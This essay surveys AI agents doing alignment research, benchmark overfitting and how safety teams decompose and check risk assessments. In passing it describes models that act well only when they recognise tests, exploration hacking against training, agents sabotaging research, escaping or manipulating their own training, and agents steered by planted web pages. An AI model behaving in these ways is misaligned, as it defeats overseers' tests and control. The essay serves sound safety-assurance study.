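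Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had written about at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never got to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

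The next test gave the human ideas a better chance. In 30 new runs, the agents received one researcher's idea and had to implement it faithfully before trying to improve it. They could switch to something else after giving it a fair trial. In another 30 runs, agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

Human ideas still influenced the agents that weren't given a researcher's proposal, because before either kind of run, four other agents wrote a survey of the published research for them to start from. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score, down from 29%, although the researchers tried each condition only once. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training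 the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. A researcher who has read the same papers as the agents may have little to add in a single proposal.

The agents also did better with a production model than in the earlier study. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Its best solution brought the model to 65% on an automated behavioural audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. This agent worked on the production model directly, without having to carry over a method from a much smaller one. It also had less freedom, since it could write training data but not change the training method.

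### Why starting points helped in only one study

Distinct directions helped the agents in the first study, but ideas from experienced researchers did not help in the second. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain the different results.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A vague direction | A complete method written by a researcher |
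| Variety within a team | A different direction for each agent | One idea for the whole team, or five ideas in a smaller test |
| What all agents had | Code for earlier methods | A survey of the literature |
| Amount of evidence | One team with directions, one without | 30 runs with an idea, 30 without, plus the smaller test |
| Result | Faster progress and a higher final score | No gain |

In the main test by Chen and colleagues, every agent on a team received the same idea, which was unlikely to stop them from using similar methods. The smaller test, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), was closer to the earlier study. It compared seven teams without a human idea, seven whose agents all shared one, and seven whose five agents each had a different one. Teams with five ideas began with more variety, equivalent to using about 3.7 families of methods equally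 often, compared with 2.8 for teams that shared one. That advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team had narrowed to the equivalent of 1.3 families. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas didn't keep the agents working on different approaches for long, whereas the vague directions in the earlier study did. A complete method may be easier to compare with the leading methods and drop than a general direction such as "use interpretability tools". This is unconfirmed, because neither study gave some agents vague directions and others complete methods written by the same people.

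Variety may also matter less for some problems. If the literature already contains a good way to reduce sycophancy, agents lose little by all adopting it. Chen and colleagues found no clear relation between how broadly the agents searched and how well they did. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with more varied ideas tended to do better on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning competitions. Weak-to-strong supervision is probably more like those competitions, since the approach that undirected agents favoured was not the best one.

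Agents that get stuck can sometimes make progress again without new ideas from people. *Fork-and-Flush* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) found that separate runs of the same agent on the same task often got stuck at very different scores, and that much more computing didn't close the gap. Periodically splitting the agent into several copies did help. Each copy kept the files but started a new conversation, and the work continued from whichever copy scored highest. Across 13 tasks, the average score was 66% higher than for a single uninterrupted run with the same computing budget. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues already began a new session for every attempt, with only a file of notes from earlier ones. That may be another reason why a new idea from outside added so little.

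The evidence that distinct directions help comes from a comparison between two teams, so some of the benefit could be luck. The finding that human ideas didn't help is based on many more runs, but it covers only problems with a large literature and ready-made benchmarks.

### Choosing experiments without running them

In both Anthropic studies, the agents wrote and ran their own code, so a high score could reflect skilful programming as much as good choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by limiting the model under test to describing experiments and interpreting the results, while a second AI, the same one every time, did all the programming. The eight AI research tasks included training a model to resist hostile prompts. People wrote the tasks, supplied the data and scoring rules, and set a limit of 40 hours on one processor.

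Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same programming assistant under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best expert 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied widely between tasks.

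This is strong evidence that a model can choose good experiments once it has a problem and a score. The experts were still better at one thing, telling real improvements from noise. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

In a further test on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule. The models knew that someone would score their work but not how, so they had to decide what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only four tasks. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had known the scoring rule. Both models nearly always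 built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

Choosing a measure is part of breaking down a problem. This variant asked the models to do some of that work, but someone else had still decided what the research was for.

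Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most followed a known recipe or combined published techniques, and some altered a technique. None of these submissions, and none of the human experts', contained a component that was new to the literature. The tasks evidently rewarded good use of existing ideas, so they provide little evidence about whether people or models would be better at finding new ones.

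### When agents pick the project

Agents had the most freedom in an experiment by Averroes Labs, which Fantl (2026) summarises in *Dear autonomous researcher*. Each of 120 agents chose its own AI safety project, so people fixed only the field. The agents' choices overlapped as much as if each had picked at random from about 60 equally likely projects, giving any two agents about a 1 in 60 chance of choosing the same one. According to Fantl, people spread out far more.

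Crowding happens because the project that looks best to one agent probably looks best to its copies too. To avoid this, each agent writes its own small decomposition. The agent divides the field into five to ten options, lists two or three example projects under each, and weights each option by how promising its examples are. It then uses a random number generator to pick an option and divides that option in the same way, until it reaches a single project. With this method, the agents' choices were as spread out as if they had been divided evenly among about 890 projects, which would leave only about eight matching pairs. The choices of agents that listed the options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help.

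So random numbers can do some of what the nine vague suggestions did in the weak-to-strong study, but they can't add an option the agent never listed. Fantl also says nobody could measure how much is lost when the draw sends an agent to a project it considers less promising.

Others can also influence the choice. Fantl's team ran about 5,300 agents that were looking for a research direction, and added to their search results a link to a letter recommending the random draw. When the team changed only the letter's title, the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method rose from 4 out of 20 to 15 out of 16. The purpose was harmless, but a company that lets agents choose their own questions may also give some influence to whoever writes the web pages they find.

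There is less evidence about whether agents choose good projects. *TASTE* tested whether models prefer the same proposals as safety researchers, and most models did no better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by six models in four research areas with the work of human research communities. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as the communities but seldom the same concrete approaches. They reached 18% of the human level on a measure of how well their ideas matched the community's.

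Like *TASTE*, this measure rewards agreement with other researchers, so a proposal that fills a gap in the field would score poorly because it matches no one else's work. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this with a blind review, in which experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. This suggests that most of the unusual ideas were weak, although the experts were only predicting success. The finding is also consistent with the good results on TasteVal, where a model could run an experiment, see that it had failed and choose a better one. A model writing a proposal has to get the approach right without that feedback.

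Larger groups of agents have had similar limits. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which people set the research topics and agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed 936 studies. The agents often corrected their own claims before publication but produced few new ideas.

### What the benchmarks left out

The people who chose the benchmarks had a large effect on whether the agents' work was useful. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but it closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three more teams, each given a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved the model's score on it, but on average their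 best methods made almost no difference on benchmarks they hadn't seen.

These agents chose their steps well for the target they had, but the target was flawed. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to foresee which benchmarks will lead to a method that works more widely, and they recommend using as many as possible. There may be no benchmark for failures that are new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a test, and the agents then have no score to improve. The safety team's missing question about undoing damage is an example.

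AI can therefore choose its steps well within a measurable problem that people have set, sometimes better than experts can. These experiments did not test whether AI or people could find the right problem. The 28 researchers proposed remedies for failures that already had benchmarks, TasteVal's experts received their tasks from someone else, and Averroes Labs measured how widely agents spread out but did not determine which of their projects were worth doing.

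## Combining the answers and checking for gaps

Suppose AI agents and engineers have done good work on all three of the safety team's subquestions and honestly reported how likely each answer is to be wrong. The research agent passed its behavioural tests, the probes showed no deception, and the attackers found no serious failure. The manager can still reach the wrong verdict if the answers tend to be wrong in the same cases.

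Bowkis and colleagues describe this as one of two ways automated alignment research could mislead people, the other being mistakes in individual results. They imagine that agents have written ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same theory of what drives an AI agent's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, they all lose their value. The overall safety assessment would then be far too confident, even though the uncertainty stated in each paper was correct.

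### Three tests with one flaw

Suppose the company has three tests for dangerous models, and each test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three tests miss is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

Now suppose half of each test's misses have a single cause: the model recognises the testing software and behaves well. This happens 5% of the time, and then all three tests miss. Otherwise each test misses for reasons of its own about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three miss is now

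0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 5.0%,

or 50 times as high.

If the manager initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and safe models always pass, one passed test lowers her estimate to about 1 in 90. Passing three independent tests would lower it to about 1 in 9,000. With the shared flaw, passing all three lowers it only to about 1 in 180, half of what it was after the first test. Passing a hundred more tests with the same flaw would hardly change it.

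The evaluators who ran the tests all correctly reported a 10% miss rate, but none of them could have found the problem in those figures. Finding it required asking whether the model could recognise all three tests. Unless the decomposer writes that subquestion, nobody has the job of answering it.

Ignoring shared errors can also make a system look less safe than it is, as when the team multiplied its confidence in twenty behavioural tests. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) allow multiplication only for independent subclaims, and mention a more cautious rule that adds up the doubts. With eight subclaims at 95% each, multiplying gives 66% and the cautious rule gives 60%, a fairly small difference. Caution makes a much bigger difference for the three tests. If the manager knows nothing about how their misses are related, she can't rule out that they all miss exactly the same models.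 The chance that all three miss could then be as high as 10%, so she should give the company no credit for the second and third tests.

### Finding the connections

According to Bowkis and colleagues, correlated errors have three sources. AI agents may share weights, training data and flaws in the reward they were trained on. Human reviewers share biases. Studies by different people or agents may use the same methods and assumptions.

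Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers that rely on the same technique for reading a model's internals. Others can't be found by comparing results two at a time. Suppose three tests each miss half of all dangerous models, and any two together miss a quarter, as independent tests would. All three together could still miss a quarter, while independent tests would miss only an eighth. Connections can also appear suddenly. If the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

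One tool for this problem is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which uncertainties depend on which others and gives probabilities for each dependence. Bloomfield and Rushby use such networks for individual steps of an argument, but admit that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed, by slightly changing the proposals' own examples, that every method could give implausible results. A more basic limit is that the network contains only the dependences somebody thought to draw, so it can have the same gaps as a list of subquestions.

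Bowkis and colleagues think existing scalable oversight methods don't handle this well. Debate, for example, usually breaks a claim into steps that together imply it, so the answers are easy to recombine. An overall safety assessment, however, has to combine probabilities that depend on each other in complicated ways.

They also consider using less evidence so that people have less to read. An agent could pick out a few key papers, but then the company must trust the agent's choice. Or the agent could write a small number of new papers that summarize the whole collection's findings, and developers could score these by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. However, if all ten original papers assumed the same wrong theory, a summary that also assumed it would get an excellent score.

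Another approach is to deliberately collect different kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare this with running two different versions of a program, so that the system fails only if both do. If the model recognises tests, a fourth behavioural test would add little to the manager's confidence. Showing that the company can restore everything the agent can delete would add much more, because a backup works whether or not the model noticed the tests. So looking for independent evidence can lead the manager to ask the missing question about damage.

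### Claiming that the list is complete

If whoever chooses the subquestions has to state that they are enough to answer the original question, other people can challenge that statement. Safety cases can require this. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, an author who breaks a claim into subclaims must add a "side-claim" explaining why the subclaims are adequate, unless they logically imply the claim.

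Buhl uses this notation in the safety case for a research agent trained through debate. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, and the sketch lists three ways it could cause unacceptable harm: sabotaging research, sending out malicious code, and escaping. The side-claim is that these are all the relevant failure modes, and the proposed evidence is threat modelling with expert help. The reasoning behind the list is more reassuring than the experts' agreement would be. An agent in a sealed datacentre can affect the world only through what it sends out or by escaping, and what it sends out is either research papers or something it shouldn't send. A company can therefore get a nearly complete list by restricting the system first. The safety team's own agent has access to the company's files, so its list of possible harms has no similar limit.

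Elsewhere in the same safety case, Buhl and colleagues claim that the main obstacle to successful debate training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain high-scoring strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave the box for its evidence empty. With this notation, a reader can see at once where the argument is weak, which is harder with a plain list of three subquestions.

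Bloomfield and Rushby want such steps to be deductive, so that the subclaims guarantee the conclusion. If an argument works through a list of hazards, its author needs evidence that the list is complete. Their example is a claim that a testing process is sound, supported by three subclaims: the method for judging results is correct, the procedure is correct, and the engineers tested the actual software. A side condition adds that nothing else threatens the process. Authors who can't yet support a condition like this can insert a placeholder, "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder. When they experiment with numbers to see where more work would help most, they might give the placeholder a confidence of 1%.

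The difficulty is finding good evidence for completeness. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. For evidence e and claim c, one popular measure is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

which is close to 1 for strong evidence and close to 0 for weak evidence. Suppose the manager shows her list to experts, who report nothing missing. They would always report this about a complete list. If they would also report it about 80% of incomplete lists, the measure is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. If they overlooked only 10% of omissions, it would be 0.9/1.1, or 0.82.

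The manager could estimate how much her experts overlook by deleting a subquestion before she shows them the list, as psychologists did when they removed branches from a fault tree for a car. The experts' approval is weak evidence that the list is complete if only two in ten ask about the deleted subject, and stronger evidence if nine do. Even then, they may be worse at noticing a danger that nobody at the company has thought of.

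Some lists are openly incomplete. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post about the report, notes that these aren't the only possible risks. Acknowledging this is better than implying that the list is complete, but low estimates for all three risks still don't put an upper limit on the total risk.

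### Looking for objections

In Assurance 2.0, a reason to doubt a claim is called a defeater. It may show that the evidence is too weak or provide evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search for defeaters systematically and record what they did about each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to an argument about cyber attacks that includes the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day. Developers must refute any objection to such a claim, fix the problem it identifies, or openly accept the remaining risk. If they can't remove a serious doubt, the safety case has failed.

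Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It reasoned that a model would need two abilities to do so, stealth equal to that of the most skilled people and a basic understanding of its own situation, and evaluations indicated that Gemini lacked them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for routes to harm that this breakdown left out.

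The reviewers found that ordinary mistakes can do enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers also described slower routes to harm, such as a model or careless staff weakening an AI company's safeguards, which a later model then exploits. They also judged the evaluations to be less independent than their number suggested.

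These findings show that an outside team can find omissions, but they don't all count equally against DeepMind. Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both accidents were also honest errors, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with misaligned models. The reviewers couldn't tell whether mistakes were supposed to be in scope. Still, the accidents weaken the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They apply more directly to a company with a research agent, since its root question also covers mistakes.

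The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or about four months of full-time work in total, which was enough for only one round of comments. An AI company that releases models every few months would have to start such a review early or delay a release.

Two of the researchers behind this review later worked with four others on a safety case for an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 defeaters. One concerns a claim that four properties of the safeguards are jointly sufficient, which holds only if no single failure could affect all four. The three tests had the same problem, and here a search for objections revealed it. The defeater had high severity and remained unresolved.

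Another defeater concerns the claim that the company has identified all remaining risks. After using the agent for months, employees may change how they work in ways nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues conclude that more evidence or better arguments can't settle this. So even a careful search may end with somebody accepting a doubt, and a claim of completeness may have no open objections only because people stopped looking.

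There are easier ways to make a safety case look thorough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably easily answered objections included to impress, and recommends recording the reasons for every dismissal so that reviewers can check them. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports the worry that asking researchers to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. It also includes researcher Joshua Clymer's remark that most of the value of safety cases will probably come from clearer thinking among the people who write them. That benefit would shrink if they left the writing to an AI.

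It also matters when the problem is broken down. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases that developers write only when a model is ready to deploy. In aerospace, they argue, engineers justify their confidence by the decisions they made throughout development, not just by test aircraft not crashing. Without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. A decomposer who starts when the model is ready to deploy will naturally ask what the company can still test. By then it may be too late to do much about a question such as whether the training rewarded convincing reports over true ones.

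### Writing a list before seeing the AI's

The manager could write her own subquestions before asking a model for any. This would take her an hour or an afternoon and give her a list to compare with the model's eight. If her list included "Can we restore deleted data?" and the model's didn't, she would see the difference immediately. If she read the model's list first, she might never think of that question, just as students who saw a fault tree with missing branches mostly failed to supply them.

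The best support for this comes from the review of DeepMind's safety case, which advises reviewers to work out routes to harm for themselves before looking at the developer's analysis. It also suggests that they work individually before discussing their lists, to avoid groupthink. This advice is based on experience, not on a comparison of teams that worked in different orders. The reviewers didn't fully follow it themselves, because they had read DeepMind's argument before they drew up their own routes.

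Writing her own list first preserves what the manager already knows, but can't add anything she has never heard of. It may also make her too attached to that list. If she doesn't see the point of the model's question about hijacking by outsiders, she might reject it because it doesn't fit under her headings. It would help if she could drop one of the model's subquestions only after writing down why a bad answer to it wouldn't change her verdict.

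### Asking separate groups for rival lists

Two groups of people can also write separate lists of subquestions. Organisations have two well-known ways of using disagreement. In devil's advocacy, one person or group attacks a plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a second group starts from different assumptions and develops a rival plan, and the two groups then debate the assumptions. Dialectical inquiry has an advantage for finding omitted considerations, because the second group needn't start from the first group's subquestions.

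Bloomfield and Rushby propose something close to each of these. A different team can write a countercase, which argues that the system is not safe and needs only one strong objection to succeed. Alternatively, people can argue for several related but different claims, such as safety in another environment. Bloomfield and Rushby think a countercase can be too independent, because one with a completely different structure may raise objections unrelated to the original argument. In 2020 they wrote that the usefulness of both ideas still needed to be evaluated.

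The DeepMind review has since produced three countercases, in which it argued that the company had relied too heavily on its evaluations, on human oversight, and on testing the product without examining the organisation that built it. The last omission is hard to find by checking a list of subclaims, because every subclaim could be about the model and every answer could be correct.

Outside reviewers have also examined real risk assessments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an internal review by two colleagues and an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In a later report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did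 not adequately support this conclusion. In both cases the reviewers responded to a report that Anthropic had already written, which takes less work than writing a rival list of subquestions but makes it easier to miss whatever Anthropic missed.

If two groups write separate lists, the overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how much both groups have missed. Suppose one group lists 12 considerations, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both. The second group found half of what the first group found, so it has perhaps found half of everything, which suggests a total of 20. The two lists together contain 16, leaving about 4 that neither group has found. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake: they mark the fish from one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

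The estimate assumes that the groups' lists are independent, so correlation is a problem here too. Suppose the groups had the same training and 9 considerations appeared on both lists. The estimated total would then be about 13, and the two lists would already contain 13 between them, so the company would think it had found everything. Two engineers from the same team, or two copies of the same model, would probably produce lists like these. The company would do better to ask an engineer, someone who manages its backups and someone who investigates fraud. Their lists will be harder to combine, and each will include questions the other people consider irrelevant.

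### Letting answerers reject the question

The engineer who trained the probe knew about the unreliable backups but had no reason to mention them. The company could change this by telling her the root question and ending every assignment with two more, which would take her a few minutes to answer: "Is this the right thing to ask?" and "What should we have asked instead?"

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had good reason to reject part of their question, because DeepMind had not defined the "severe harm" it claimed its model couldn't cause. They considered a proper review impossible without a definition, so they supplied their own and carried on. They wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. An answerer who can't send a question back has to guess what it means, and the manager who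 receives the answer may not see that it rests on a guess.

Barrett and colleagues propose something similar for the manager making the decision. She writes down what she understands about the system, the safety argument and the decision, as well as what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. If she feels uneasy, she treats that as a reason to look for an objection. They devised tests of a manager's understanding, such as asking her to predict what would happen if a safeguard failed, but haven't yet given them to anyone.

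This check gives up some of the benefits of splitting the question. Answerers need more context, and an engineer who knows that a launch depends on her probe may feel pressure to report a good result. The company could have her submit her answer before she learns the root question. The check may also produce far too many suggestions. If 20 answerers each propose five questions, somebody must read all 100 and decide which matter, and a persuasive but trivial one may displace an important one, as Wentworth feared would happen in a large tree of people. The company could start with suggestions that several people made independently, but an important one may come from a single engineer if nobody else knows about the backups.

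### Comparing with a direct answer

The manager can also ask people for the probability that the research agent will do serious harm, without showing them any subquestions. Suppose the recombined answer is 6%, and five engineers say 5%, 5%, 8%, 25% and 30%. The reasons behind the two highest answers matter more than the average. If one of those engineers says "I assumed we couldn't restore the files", the manager has found an omission from the list after five short conversations. She should collect these answers before anyone sees the list, since an engineer who has just read about tests, probes and attacks will probably think about those.

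Direct answers are less useful for measuring the risk. An engineer who puts it at 5% has no record of similar launches to check that figure against, and may be reluctant to give a high estimate for her own company's product. As with a model's two verdicts, the recombined answer and the direct ones may agree only because everyone has overlooked the same thing.

The comparison is most informative when the people giving the direct answers took no part in the three investigations. An engineer who spent a month on the probe will tend to base her overall impression on it, so the manager would count the same evidence twice.

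### Who chooses between the lists

These checks can leave the company with several lists of questions and no agreed way to choose among them. The simplest solution is to ask every question on every list. This works when the lists consist of separate concerns, and the only drawback is the extra work. It works less well when one group has written a chain of conditions for disaster and another has written a list of safeguards, because the same fact may appear in both and a manager who combines the results might count it twice.

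For each item on the second list, she could instead ask which answer on the first list would change if that item turned out badly. If the backups failed, no answer about tests, probes or attacks would change, so the question about backups belongs on the final list. If the probe were faulty, an answer on the first list would already reflect that.

The groups may also disagree about how to recombine the answers. A vote won't necessarily settle this, since each premise of an argument can win a majority even when most voters reject the conclusion. Somebody then has to choose the method, unless the company follows whichever one gives the higher risk estimate. That rule protects the company from some omissions, but it also lets any group block a model by writing a frightening enough list.

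Barrett and colleagues want the person accountable for the outcome to understand the safety argument, as well as how someone framed the decision and why. In their trial, an invented company first asked whether to deploy its coding agent. The evidence wasn't good enough, so the question became whether to keep investing in safeguards and in the safety case. This new root question had different subquestions, including whether the expected benefits justified the cost, which the researchers admitted they had not analysed.

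An outside group can challenge the choice of subquestions without making it. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to change its public report in line with the update. METR could publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still wrote the report. Likewise, the manager can let other people or AIs write every list of subquestions, but she still has to decide which one to use. If she writes down why she left a question out, the next reviewer can object to her reason.
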